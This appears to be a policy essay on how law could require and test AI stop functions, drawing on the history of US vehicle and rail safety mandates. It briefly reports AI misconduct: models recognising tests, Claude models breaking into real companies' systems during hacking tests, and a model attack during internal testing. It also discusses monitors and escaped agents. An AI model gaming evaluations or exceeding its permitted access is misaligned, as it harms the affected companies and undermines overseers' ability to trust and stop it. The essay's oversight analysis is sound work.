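In August 2026 Anthropic published a report that rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

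The review was useful partly because METR read the internal version. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's own report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the text. It redacted nothing, and its comments led to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for that restraint, but a regulator should not have to rely on it. A reviewer who reads a company's account of its tests is also in a weaker position than California's engineers, who had a Volkswagen in the laboratory.

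METR got better terms for a second review in November, which covered the risk that AI might speed up its own development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data and that METR could disclose whether redactions had affected its findings. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that models in July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Access also varies in tests of the models themselves. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2 before its release, it had API access and some information from Anthropic, and the company could edit the summary. None of these three exercises tested whether anyone could stop a model.

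Cotra doubts that audits can do much yet, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to certifying that a model will never resist being stopped, but a weaker objection to audits that count how many copies stopped and how long they took.

### Checks a rule can require

A drafter can choose from at least six checks, and each has a blind spot.

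| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced drills | A stop that works only when staff have prepared | Rare faults, and models that recognise the drill |
| Outside testers | Easy tests and selective reporting | Systems the testers cannot reach |
| In-use testing | A gap between test results and ordinary operation | Emergencies, and tasks too important to interrupt |
| Logs | Copies that kept running or restarted later | Activity nobody recorded or thought to search |
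| Disclosure of changes | Updates that make old test results obsolete | Behaviour the company doesn't know about |
| Protected reporting by staff | Concealment and known faults | Faults nobody inside has noticed |

Unannounced drills take little extra effort and catch a common weakness. Suppose a stop works only when two particular engineers are at their desks during a 40-hour week. A drill announced for Tuesday morning will succeed, but one held at a random hour of the week will fail about 76 percent of the time. If two such drills are held, at least one will fail about 94 percent of the time. Drill orders should arrive through the same channel and with the same signature as real ones, so that neither the staff nor the model can tell from the message alone that it is a drill.

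A surprise drill must produce clear records that the company can see. In the early 1970s the EPA tested more than a thousand cars in use and found many failures, but its notes were too poor for it to take the results to court. It then began letting manufacturers inspect each car beforehand and watch the test, which left them little to dispute afterwards. An AI company can't inspect a surprise drill in advance, but it could agree to the general procedure and receive a full recording the same day.

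Who pays the outside testers matters a good deal. In Gujarat, India, factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck a sample of the readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than those the factories hired to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories assigned to them went on to reduce their pollution. A stop rule could fund testers the same way, through a levy on developers. It would also have to guarantee access to unreleased models, because outsiders can't test a model the developer hasn't announced, whereas anyone could rent a Volkswagen and put instruments in it.

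For in-use testing, the EPA borrows two- or three-year-old cars from their owners and tests up to five of each kind. An AI regulator could send stop orders to a random sample of a model's copies doing ordinary work and compare the results with the official test. If the model's failure rate in the official test was 1 percent, 9 or more failures in 300 stop orders would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 200 such samples. The regulator would have to leave out copies doing work that is dangerous to interrupt, and those may be the copies where a failure to stop matters most.

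Logs reveal violations only if someone searches the right ones. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that the search overlooked a set of records containing a fourth case. Those records had existed since January, but staff found them only in August, while preparing material requested by METR, an outside organization. The company then searched some 481 million records and found no other case as serious. A rule should therefore let examiners choose which records to search. The cloud company's count of machines in use would also be a useful check in case an AI system or an employee alters the developer's logs.

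A duty to disclose can succeed where a badly worded performance rule fails. California required cars from 1996 to have a system that detected fuel vapour leaks. Its regulators made a hole 0.04 inches wide in the systems of several state employees' Toyotas, drove the cars and found that the warning light did not always come on. Toyota argued that the rule required the detector to work only under conditions that occurred in the official test, and California lost the case in 2000. The federal government had sued Toyota in 1999 for failing to disclose the detector's limits, and the company settled in 2003 at an estimated cost of $34 million. California also rewrote its rule to specify how often the detector must run in real driving.

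An AI developer should likewise have to report every condition in which its stop function is slower, weaker or switched off. It should also report changes to a model or to the software around it before relying on old test results. The regulator would still need to repeat the tests, because a model can develop behavior in training that the developer hasn't noticed and so can't report.

Employees often know about violations before regulators do. General Motors' technicians knew what the Cadillac setting did to emissions, but the EPA learned this only from the company's files. A stop rule could give staff and contractors a confidential channel to the regulator, forbid retaliation and void any confidentiality agreement that would keep them from using the channel. The regulator should also welcome reports from competitors, since a competitor helped expose the truck engines.

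## Check that a required stop works reliably and is accepted in use

Drills and inspections can show whether a company has the stop function it claims. A stop that passes them can still cause trouble in daily use, by halting systems that are working properly or by annoying people until they disconnect it. American transport regulators have dealt with both problems in vehicles that automatically stop or are prevented from starting. Congress rejected the seat-belt interlock, a court suspended the antilock rule for trucks, automatic train braking arrived five years late, and a 2021 mandate for drunk-driver detection has not yet led to a regulation.

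### The seat-belt interlock

Most new American cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in front had fastened their belts. Carmakers had asked for this interlock as an alternative to airbags. A switch in each front seat detected weight, and another in the buckle detected a fastened belt. A circuit checked that the buckle had closed after somebody sat down, so that owners could not leave the belts permanently fastened behind them. Manufacturers already knew how to make all these parts, so the interlock requirement was close to a technology-following rule.

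The interlock requirement took effect in August 1973 and, by one measure, it worked. Leon Robertson of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, observed drivers in several cities. Nearly 60 percent of those in interlock cars wore belts, compared with under 30 percent in 1973 cars that had only a buzzer and a light.

Owners hated the interlock. A bag of groceries or a dog could trigger the seat switch as a passenger would, and a faulty switch could strand a driver who had buckled up. Many people disconnected the wiring. In October 1974, fourteen months after the rule took effect, Congress forbade the government to require interlocks.

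The same law limited any required seat-belt buzzer to eight seconds, a restriction that lasted until 2012, and let Congress veto future rules on automatic crash protection. Two years later, Transportation Secretary Coleman suspended the airbag requirement partly because he feared a similar revolt. Because of the interlock, the regulator lost milder tools as well as the device itself.

Better sensors would have removed some complaints, but probably not the main one. Most drivers at the time did not want to wear a belt, so the interlock was a nuisance even when it worked as designed. States began passing seat-belt laws in 1984, and about nine in ten people in front seats now buckle up without an interlock.

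### Truck brakes that failed on the road

In 1970 NHTSA proposed requiring a truck travelling at 60 miles an hour on a dry road to stop within 217 feet, without leaving a 12-foot lane or locking its wheels for more than a moment. Manufacturers said they needed much stronger front brakes and an antilock device, a small computer on each axle that senses when a wheel is about to lock and briefly releases the brake. NHTSA set criteria for antilock devices but said the rule did not require them. The Ninth Circuit found in *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978) that in practice nobody could comply without one.

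The technology seemed close to ready because some cars and aircraft had antilock brakes and some trucks could easily meet the stopping-distance limit. Meeting it in mass production was harder because similar trucks could differ in stopping distance by as much as 20 percent, according to General Motors. To be sure that every truck passed, manufacturers built in extra braking power, which made a truck harder to control if the antilock device failed. NHTSA loosened the limit in steps to 293 feet and delayed the starting date for trucks from January 1972 to March 1975.

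The devices then failed in service. Radio interference could make the brakes fail without warning. Some warning lights did not come on when the system had failed, and others flashed constantly until drivers or fleet managers disconnected them. Greyhound disconnected the antilock devices on its new buses when the buses were delivered. Two spot checks by the trucking company Consolidated Freightways found 65 and 48 percent of its trailers' devices malfunctioning, and one by General Motors found 59 percent not working.

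NHTSA relied on assurances from some manufacturers, a lack of reported accidents and tests of three tractor-trailers. More than a year after the rule took effect, the agency's lawyers admitted that it had done no compliance testing. The court held that NHTSA had to establish "with all reasonable probability" that its rule did not make the roads more dangerous. The court struck down the required stopping distance from 60 miles an hour, which suspended the need for antilock brakes and heavier front axles until NHTSA had better evidence.

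Inspecting a few trailers would have exposed the problem. If 48 percent of devices were broken, the chance that ten randomly chosen trailers would all have working ones was about 1 in 700. The surveys covered few vehicles and came from companies that disliked the rule, so NHTSA had reason to run its own.

The judges also objected to the test track. A road's grip changes with wear and weather, so manufacturers had to aim for shorter stopping distances than the rule required in case the official track was slippery. NHTSA said it allowed for this by testing on a road with more grip, but the court wanted the allowance written into the rule. Drafters of AI rules should expect developers to leave a similar margin. If a developer must halt every copy of a model within ten minutes and its stopping times vary, it will aim for five, and may meet that target by cutting power to tasks that needed eight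 minutes to finish safely.

The court was right about the testing, but it set no deadline for NHTSA to produce the evidence. The agency did not require antilock brakes again until 1995, after it had followed about 200 tractors and 50 trailers through ordinary commercial service. European countries had already begun to require the devices, and the electronics were much better than in 1975.

The new rule explicitly required antilock brakes, with a lamp to warn of malfunctions, on tractors from March 1997 and on trailers and most other air-braked trucks from March 1998. NHTSA set the stopping distance for a loaded tractor at 355 feet, far looser than the limit the court had rejected, and in 2009 reduced it to 250 feet for most new tractors. The test methods had changed, so these distances are only roughly comparable with the old ones. Still, it seems sensible that NHTSA first made manufacturers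 produce a dependable device and later required shorter stops.

Kirk Allen estimated in a 2010 NHTSA evaluation that antilock brakes on the tractor reduced reported crashes by about 3 percent. That modest gain is worthwhile across so many trucks, but it could easily have disappeared if the devices had been as unreliable as the first ones.

### Positive train control

Positive train control works out whether a train can stop in time and applies the brakes if the engineer does not. A computer on the locomotive holds a map of the track, follows the train's position and receives signal settings by radio. It calculates the stopping distance from the train's speed, weight and length and the slope of the track.

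In September 2008 a commuter train ran a red signal at Chatsworth in Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Investigators found that the commuter train's engineer had been texting. The next month Congress passed a law requiring automatic braking by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain very poisonous cargoes. The system had to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from speeding, entry into work zones and movement through a wrongly set switch.

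Parts of this already existed. Amtrak used one version on some of its northeastern track, and the freight railroad BNSF had tested another. But no version worked across the national network, where railroads constantly run locomotives on one another's lines. A Union Pacific locomotive on BNSF track had to be able to use BNSF's map, signals and messages without the crew changing equipment at the boundary. The large freight railroads had to agree on message formats, build new radios and obtain frequencies for them. Amtrak kept its own system in the northeast, so some locomotives there needed to work with both systems.

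Predicting stopping distance was also difficult. A loaded freight train may need more than a mile to stop, and the distance varies with its cargo and the condition of its brakes. Software that overestimates the brakes may let a train run past the signal, but too cautious an estimate will stop trains that the locomotive engineer would have stopped without trouble. Improving the calculation took years.

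Some of the delay came from site reviews rather than engineering. The system needed more than 20,000 new radio poles along the tracks, and in 2013 the Federal Communications Commission halted construction because railroads had not completed the reviews that protect historic and tribal sites. Agreeing on a faster procedure took about a year.

By 2015 most railroads were on course to miss the deadline. Several warned that they would stop carrying passengers and dangerous chemicals on the affected lines rather than break the law. In October Congress gave them until the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that had installed the equipment, acquired radio frequencies, trained their staff and begun running the system on part of their track. The railroads finished the work in December 2020, on about 57,500 miles of route.

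People probably died because of the delay. Eight people died in May 2015 when an Amtrak train took a curve in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit, and three died in a derailment at DuPont, Washington, in 2017. Investigators concluded that a working system would have prevented both accidents.

The industry estimates that the large freight railroads spent roughly $11 billion and commuter railroads more than $4 billion. In 2010 the Federal Railroad Administration had estimated costs of about $10 billion to $13 billion over twenty years, against safety benefits of well under $1 billion. A regulator weighing costs and benefits would probably not have chosen this rule, but Congress required it.

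Even so, this is the most encouraging of these cases for AI stop rules, because the hard part was connecting different companies' equipment. The law bound the railroads directly, so they needed a vote in Congress to escape the deadline. The extra time Congress granted depended on equipment that inspectors could see. But the original deadline was a guess, because Congress chose it before anyone had written the common standard the whole network depended on.

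### The drunk-driving "kill switch"

The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 ordered NHTSA to require new cars to have technology that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. The technology may monitor how the person drives, measure blood alcohol, or do both. It must work "passively", which NHTSA takes to mean without any direct action by the occupants.

That word accounts for much of the difficulty. Courts already order convicted drunk drivers to blow into a device before their cars will start, and the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) credits such devices with blocking 5.7 million attempts to drive drunk (*In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006*, 2026). Few sober people would tolerate a breath test before every trip. Congress therefore asked for a device that drivers would hardly notice, but nobody sells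 one that is accurate enough.

The final rule was due on November 15, 2024, but that date "passed without action", according to *Dingell Lujan Letter to NHTSA on HALT Act* (Dingell and Lujan, 2025). NHTSA had only asked the public for information, in January 2024. Its notice listed false positives and how the car should respond to an impaired driver among the unsolved problems (NHTSA, 2024).

NHTSA's latest explanation to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), says that no car in production can passively measure whether a driver is over the legal limit. The agency also lacks a test for such technology. It has built a prototype that imitates a drunk person's breath, but no production car has a sensor to try it on. NHTSA has not decided what a car should do if it detects impairment while someone is driving, since stopping in a traffic lane could cause a crash.

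The largest obstacle is the number of sober drivers. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and NHTSA warns that even 99.9 percent accuracy could mean "millions to tens of millions" of errors. Multiplying the two figures gives even more, about 227 million. The agency also cites an estimate of 127 million alcohol-impaired trips in 2020. A device that correctly classified 99.9 percent of both drunk and sober trips would stop nearly all of those 127 million, along with about 227 million sober trips. Almost two-thirds of the trips it stopped would be sober. To reduce that share to one in ten, the device could wrongly stop only about one in 16,000 sober trips.

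This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because sensors make most of their mistakes near the legal limit and most sober drivers are well below it. But NHTSA knows of no technology that is claimed to come close to 99.9 percent. The possible benefit is also large. Crashes involving a driver over the limit killed 12,429 people in 2023, and MADD (2026) cites an estimate from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that the law would eventually save more than 10,000 lives a year.

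Opponents call the technology a "kill switch" and say that the government could use it to disable cars. *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (Hughes, 2026) explains that the rumours on social media are untrue, and MADD points out that the law does not authorise remote shutdown, tracking or access to driving data. The label has persisted nonetheless, and *‘Kill Switch’ Drunk Driving Prevention Technology Raises Concerns for Grassroots Activists* reports that nearly 200 activists asked Senator Ted Cruz to seek repeal.

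Congress continues to debate whether to fund the rule. In January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against cutting off the money, with 57 Republicans joining 211 Democrats, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *Effort to Stop Kill Switch Technology in Vehicles Fails in U.S. House*. In June the House Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 26 for a similar cut, according to Breitbart News' *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision*. Its amendment would deny money for the rule and say only that the Secretary of Transportation "may study" the technology. The committee then approved the whole funding bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026), but the cut has no effect unless it becomes law.

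As of early December 2026, NHTSA still has not issued a regulation. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column opposed to the mandate, reports that the agency had not formally proposed one by late October. The 2021 act lets the Secretary extend the deadline by up to three years, to November 2027. Opponents will have another chance to seek repeal when Congress takes up its next long-term transportation bill, which Davis (2026) expects next year in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*.

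The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, complains in *Examining ignition kill switch mandates for technology that isn’t ready* that Congress required technology that does not exist, but this is true of every technology-forcing rule, so it can't be a sufficient objection. A more serious defect is that the law set a deadline only for the regulator, so carmakers have had none to meet. H.R. 9917 has the same structure, since a company's duty to maintain the four stop capabilities depends on CISA writing a rule. A drafter could write a minimum duty into the statute that takes effect if the regulator is late.

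### Where the rules differ

| | False or unwanted stops | Reliability before the deadline | Shared standard | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seat-belt interlock** | Groceries or a bad switch could prevent starting | Simple, familiar parts | Not needed between companies | Owners disconnected it and Congress intervened |
| **Truck antilock, 1975** | The main danger was failed brakes | Hardly tested in service | The test itself was unsettled | Some drivers and fleets disconnected it |
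| **Positive train control** | Cautious software could stop trains early | Partial use before full operation | Essential, and missing in 2008 | Railroads objected to the cost and date |
| **Impaired-driver detection** | Potentially many millions a year | No passive system on sale | No agreed test | Disputed before any rule exists |

These results depended on more than reliability. The interlock was the simplest device but was in use for the shortest time, while train control was the most complicated and stayed in use. Train crews are employees working under federal rules, so they cannot disconnect a safety system because they dislike it, and passengers hardly notice it. Car owners paid for the interlock themselves, had to deal with it every morning and could complain to their representatives.

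Acceptance can also change with experience. In *Safety Sells*, a history supported by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Albaum (2005) writes that airbags prevailed over automatic belts because customers believed airbags were safer. When passenger airbags later injured children and small adults, carmakers and safety groups worked on less harmful designs and urged parents to put children in the back seat. Airbags survived the problem because they already had a good reputation, something the interlock never had.

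NHTSA now cites drivers' trust as a reason to delay a safety requirement. In November 2026 it proposed moving the deadline for improved automatic emergency braking, which stops a car before it hits something, from September 2029 to September 2031. Jerry Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the agency's head said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected" and that drivers needed to trust it. A coalition of safety groups called the delay unnecessary. Trust is a weak reason to postpone a requirement unless the regulator specifies what evidence would show that people have it.

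### Try the stop on ordinary work

A regulator should see a stop function operate on ordinary work before requiring it everywhere. AI developers can run the function in "shadow mode", which truck makers could not do. In this mode, a program that monitors an agent for dangerous behaviour records each time it would have halted the agent but lets the work continue. Staff can then check whether those decisions were right without interrupting customers. The developer would still need its existing safeguards during the trial, in case an alarm was real.

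Shadow mode is good at finding false stops because ordinary work is plentiful. By the formula in section 4, about 300,000 independent tasks without a false stop would support a limit of one false stop in 100,000 tasks, and a large developer might handle that many in a day. Missed dangers are harder to count because real dangers are rare, so examiners would have to stage some.

But a trial in which nothing stops cannot show how people will react when something does, so the next stage should be a live trial with volunteers, starting with tasks that are easy to resume. The regulator should publish the share of customers who turn the function off, weaken it or move their work to a system without it. Disconnected wires were among the first signs of trouble with the truck brakes. AI developers can often see from customers' settings whether they have turned off or weakened the function, without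 a physical inspection.

The trial also needs an end date. Six months of shadow operation and six of live use would be a reasonable starting point for functions that need only engineering. If the results are bad, the regulator should say which fault to fix and order another trial, so that a suspension does not last two decades, as the one for antilock brakes did.

### Limit false stops

A false stop halts an AI system that was working properly. It can come from a forged order, a mistaken human decision or a monitoring program that raises a false alarm. Monitoring programs need the strictest numerical limit on false alarms because they make so many decisions.

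Suppose a monitor checks a million agent tasks a day, ten of which are dangerous. It catches nearly all ten and wrongly flags only one harmless task in a thousand. That still produces about 1,000 false alarms a day, so about 99 of every 100 alarms are false.

The system's response to an alarm therefore matters as much as the alarm's accuracy. If each alarm ends the task, a thousand customers a day lose their work for no reason. If each alarm pauses the task until a person reviews it, and a review takes ten minutes, the developer needs about 21 reviewers working eight-hour days. A second check could instead examine only the flagged tasks. If its mistakes were independent of the first check's and it wrongly confirmed one harmless task in a hundred, about ten false stops a day would remain, roughly as many as the real ones. Two checks built on the same model would probably share many mistakes,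 so the regulator should test them together.

Some false stops are worth accepting. With a thousand false stops for every ten real ones, automatic stopping does more good than harm if a real stop prevents more than 100 times as much harm as a false one causes. A monitor that prevents attacks on hospitals could easily meet that condition. But the stop mostly protects people other than the customers who lose work, so those customers have reason to turn it off even when society gains. Drivers cut the wires of seat belt interlocks even though the belts protected them.

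A rule should therefore limit false stops per million tasks, with a stricter limit where an interruption does more damage. It should also require separate reporting of missed dangers. A single accuracy percentage would be almost useless, since a monitor that never stopped anything would be 99.999 percent accurate in this example. Developers could also start with agents that can move money or change other companies' systems. Breath-test interlocks are more acceptable than a device in every car partly because courts order them for drivers with a record of drunk driving.

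Officials order stops too rarely for a statistical limit to work, but the stops they order can be far too broad. When Anthropic shut down two models worldwide in June 2026 to exclude foreign nationals, it also cut off every American customer. The rule should require the narrowest stop that deals with the danger and a published explanation soon afterwards, with secrets removed.

Such limits also matter for public consent. The car mandate gives the government no remote control, but opponents have persuaded many people that it does. H.R. 9917, which its sponsors named the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, so the sponsors can't answer critics by denying that the power exists. They would have to show who may use it, on what evidence, and how a company can challenge a mistake.

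### Test the fallback

The first truck antilock systems were dangerous partly because, when they failed, the driver had powerful front brakes and no protection against locked wheels. Later rules for trains handled failure better. If the required equipment on a locomotive fails during a trip, the train can generally continue under restrictions, often at a lower speed, until it reaches a place for repair.

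An AI rule could copy this. If an agent's stop channel fails, the agent should lose its dangerous permissions, such as those to make payments or create accounts, but keep those it needs to finish safely. The software around the agent should enforce the restriction, because the agent might not follow an instruction in its prompt. The software should also alert a person, and examiners should check that the alert works. A warning that appears constantly is nearly as bad as none, as the truck drivers showed when they disconnected their warning lights.

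Customers need a fallback for when an AI system is stopped. A hospital that uses one to schedule operations should be able to switch to another system or to its staff, and should practise doing so. A backup that runs on the same model or in the same data centre would stop too. For services where people could die, the regulator should require the customer to complete a timed practice switch before the developer connects the customer's service to an emergency stop. Otherwise officials may hesitate to use the stop because they fear the interruption more than the AI.

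### Connect developers, cloud providers and customers

A stop order for an agent may have to pass from the developer to a cloud provider and several customers. If each pair of companies designs its own connection, the number of connections grows quickly. Five developers, four cloud providers and 1,000 customers allow 20,000 combinations of one developer, one provider and one customer. If all of them use a common format, each company can test its software once against a reference system run by the regulator, for a total of 1,009 tests. The regulator would also need to test a sample of real combinations, because two products can follow the same standard and still fail to work together.

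The common format should specify at least who is giving the order, which agents it applies to, how urgent it is and what each recipient must report back. It should also include a way to cancel a mistaken order. As with the official stop test, the compliance period should start only when the regulator publishes a tested version. For trains, Congress set the compliance deadline before a tested version existed.

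Small companies need an affordable way to show that they comply. In the truck case, firms that turned a bare chassis into a cement mixer or garbage truck could not road-test every vehicle, and NHTSA had told them only informally that other methods might be acceptable. The Ninth Circuit required the agency to specify one. By then, NHTSA had also required chassis builders to certify that the finished truck would comply if the company completing it followed their instructions.

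The same division of work would suit AI. A developer could certify that its model will stop if the customer connects it as instructed, and the cloud provider could certify that its machines will carry out a stop order. The customer would have to show only that it followed the instructions and that its own programs stopped too. If the system failed to stop, investigators could find out whose part was at fault, and a small retailer would not have to guarantee the behaviour of a model it cannot inspect.

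## Allow for the ways AI differs from cars

Vehicle law is a useful guide to AI only where the two technologies are alike. Few authors have checked how alike they are, and few have applied technology forcing directly to AI. Wu and Liu (2023), in *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies*, are an exception. They call a technology an "art" when engineers still work by trial and error, and they put the models underlying AI products in this category. They want regulators to prescribe the technology in such cases rather than set a performance standard, which they warn may be "tantamount to an absence of regulation" because nobody agrees on how to measure the result.

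Their main example is the catalytic converter, which they say the EPA required in every vehicle. The EPA actually set only emission limits, and Ford met them on some of its 1975 cars without a converter. Chemists also already understood the basic reaction. The case is therefore better evidence for performance standards than against them, although the warning is fair for stop functions that nobody can measure.

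Others come close to a forcing argument without using the term. Carvão (2024), a former IBM executive, writes that containing catastrophic risks will take research on the most capable models, and that regulation has to create the incentive for it. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by Arbel, Tokson and Lin, suggests that the law could make companies that develop AI's abilities also invest heavily in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. A regulator could check this spending in company accounts, but companies could relabel ordinary product work as alignment research.

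On the other side, the International Center for Law & Economics recommends "strategic forbearance" in its comments to the White House science office. Under this approach, the government would apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while it gathers evidence, and would avoid irreversible costs.

### Nobody agrees on what makes AI stoppable

Carmakers knew what clean exhaust was, but there is no settled definition of "stopping" an AI. *AI Kill Switches*, a 2026 paper by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at a Georgetown University research centre, describes possible switches at every level from the chip to the network. Blocking an internet address may be enough to stop a criminal using a commercial model, whereas stopping an agent that has escaped unnoticed may require several broader switches at once.

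A deeper objection is that a test shows less about an AI model than about a car. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) points out that a car that withstands a crash at 100 kilometres an hour should withstand one at any lower speed, because engineers understand the forces involved. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI models, so a model that passes a test may still behave unsafely in daily use, and there is no reliable way to tell how large that risk could be.

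The contrast is real but slightly overstated. Early airbags killed some children and small adults in low-speed crashes they would otherwise have survived, and a 30-mile-an-hour test with a dummy the size of an average man did not reveal the danger. Engineers were able to use physics to work out what had gone wrong and design gentler airbags. When an AI model does not stop when ordered to, its developer may be able to train the behaviour away without learning what caused it.

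In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) suggest asking whether engineers agree on a solution before a law requires one. Their example is a requirement to watermark AI-generated text, which means marking it invisibly so that software can recognise it. Experts disagree about whether anyone can do this reliably. The paper argues that rules that ignore such limits risk becoming "window dressing" or doing harm.

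Applied strictly, this test would rule out every technology-forcing rule, including the exhaust limits. It is more useful as a warning about rules whose drafters did not realise they were requiring an invention. The D.C. Circuit's three questions about diesel soot traps are a better test because they allow for technology that does not yet exist but is within reach.

A drafter can reduce the problem by separating stops that work from outside the model from those that depend on its cooperation. Ending a process, cancelling passwords and closing a network connection do not require predicting what the model will do, provided it cannot reach the controls. A rule can force these outside stops. For stops that depend on cooperation, it can require tests and published results, and limit any certificate to the conditions tested. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws on Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on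 the car industry, adds that people can judge safety only in the context where a system is used. An outside stop that works in the developer's data centre would therefore need to be tested again where a bank or hospital runs it.

### Approved models soon disappear

A car's design is more or less fixed when it leaves the factory, but AI developers replace their models so often that a regulator's approval may apply to a model nobody uses any more.

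Suppose running the full stop test takes six weeks and a developer replaces its model every twelve weeks. If the developer can release each model before the test ends, people will use untested models half the time. If it has to wait, each release is delayed by six weeks unless the test runs alongside other preparations. Car regulators had an easier version of this problem because, although carmakers needed a new certificate each model year, they introduced their cars on a predictable schedule and changed many of them only slightly.

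Rapid change also has an advantage. When the truck antilock brakes of 1975 proved faulty, somebody had to find and repair each vehicle. An AI developer can correct the software on its own servers in hours. It can also go back to the previous AI model, which no carmaker could do with cars it had already sold.

The drafter can write the duty so that less of it expires with each new model. The channel that carries a stop order, the list of running copies and the power to cancel an agent's passwords can outlast a particular model, so they would need only a short check at each release and a full test when they change. Only the tests of the model's behaviour would have to start again each time. The regulator could begin those before release on a nearly finished version, then repeat a sample on the final one.

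### A developer can use what it cannot sell

A carmaker has little use for a car it can't sell, but an AI developer can use an unapproved model internally to write software or do research. A ban on sales might encourage developers to keep their strongest models in-house, where outsiders see less of them. The Hugging Face attack came from a model in an internal test. A developer can also publish a model's weights, or run the model from another country.

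However, the law can apply before a sale. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the European Commission's AI Office as well as to the public. The paper contrasts this with assessments that American state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. This one report shows that a company may answer to a regulator for something that happened before release, but it doesn't show that Europe could have stopped the model.

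A drafter could make the duty begin when a company first connects a model above a certain size to the internet or lets it act without supervision, whether or not anyone pays for it. Publishing weights should require its own test beforehand, because a developer cannot recall them the way a carmaker can recall cars.

Location is harder to allow for. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) takes its title from the British government's objection to a shutdown power, which is that one country's switch cannot stop another country's AI. This was less of a problem for exhaust rules because a foreign car had to pass through a port before it could pollute an American city. Volvo and Honda had to meet American limits wherever they built their cars. A country can similarly make compliance a condition of selling AI services to its hospitals, banks and ministries,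 which puts pressure on foreign developers that want those customers. That condition gives no protection against a developer that does not want them, or against an attack over the internet.

### The missing suppliers

Outside companies did much to develop the catalysts that carmakers said they could not supply. Because the converter sat in the exhaust pipe, a chemicals company could work on it without designing an engine, although carmakers still had to adapt their engines to it.

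Some stop functions allow the same division of labour. Cloud companies can shut down machines, and security firms can build tools that watch agents and cancel their passwords. Feldgoise and colleagues note that the organisation able to operate a switch may not be the one that made or owns the AI, so there are several possible suppliers. Chipmakers are another possible supplier. Slashdot excerpted a 2024 proposal for chips that carry a digital licence. A regulator would renew the licence periodically, and the chip would slow down or stop working if the licence expired. The proposal acknowledged that the mechanism could be risky, and criminals who broke into it might be able to switch off other people's computers.

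Developers mostly build the parts closer to the model themselves, and an outsider has little chance of selling a training method for a model it can't train. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI rebuilt its response system after the Hugging Face incident and wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with one AI system monitoring others. This is welcome, but it leaves the regulator with only the developers' word on what is possible.

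*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments deliberately create a market. They would set the outcomes they want and require AI companies to buy regulatory services from licensed private firms, which would compete to find better ways of achieving those outcomes. These firms would have a reason to invest in stop tests and monitoring tools, but also to please the companies that hire them. The same incentive led auditors in Gujarat to report false pollution readings. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would likely be a customer of these firms. To reduce the incentive to please customers, governments could assign the firms to developers, as researchers did with the auditors, but this would remove some of the competition that is supposed to drive invention.

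A less ambitious step is to write each requirement so that an outsider could meet it. A security firm can build and sell a product that meets the requirement "Cancel an agent's access at every connected company within five minutes," but not one that meets "Ensure that the model remains controllable."

### One failure may be too many

An extra year of dirty exhaust did roughly a year's worth of additional harm, so Judge Leventhal could treat a short postponement as tolerable. The lack of a stop function may do no harm for years and then leave people unable to prevent a disaster. That makes it much harder to say whether people should use AI without one during the lead time.

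Suppose the lack of a stop function adds a 1 percent chance each year of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The risk over a three-year lead time is then about 3 percent, and each year of delay costs about $10 billion on average. If the yearly chance is 0.01 percent, a year's delay costs $100 million, which may be less than the AI services are worth. Nobody knows the real chance, and much of the disagreement over regulation is about how high it is.

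Arbel and colleagues argue that this uncertainty justifies caution. They favour a "maximin" strategy, which means choosing the policy whose worst plausible outcome is least bad, and would require companies to get approval before developing or using new AI systems. Maximin is reasonable when the worst outcome is clearly worse under one policy than another. It gives less guidance when the same disaster could happen under every policy, for example because a foreign developer might cause it.

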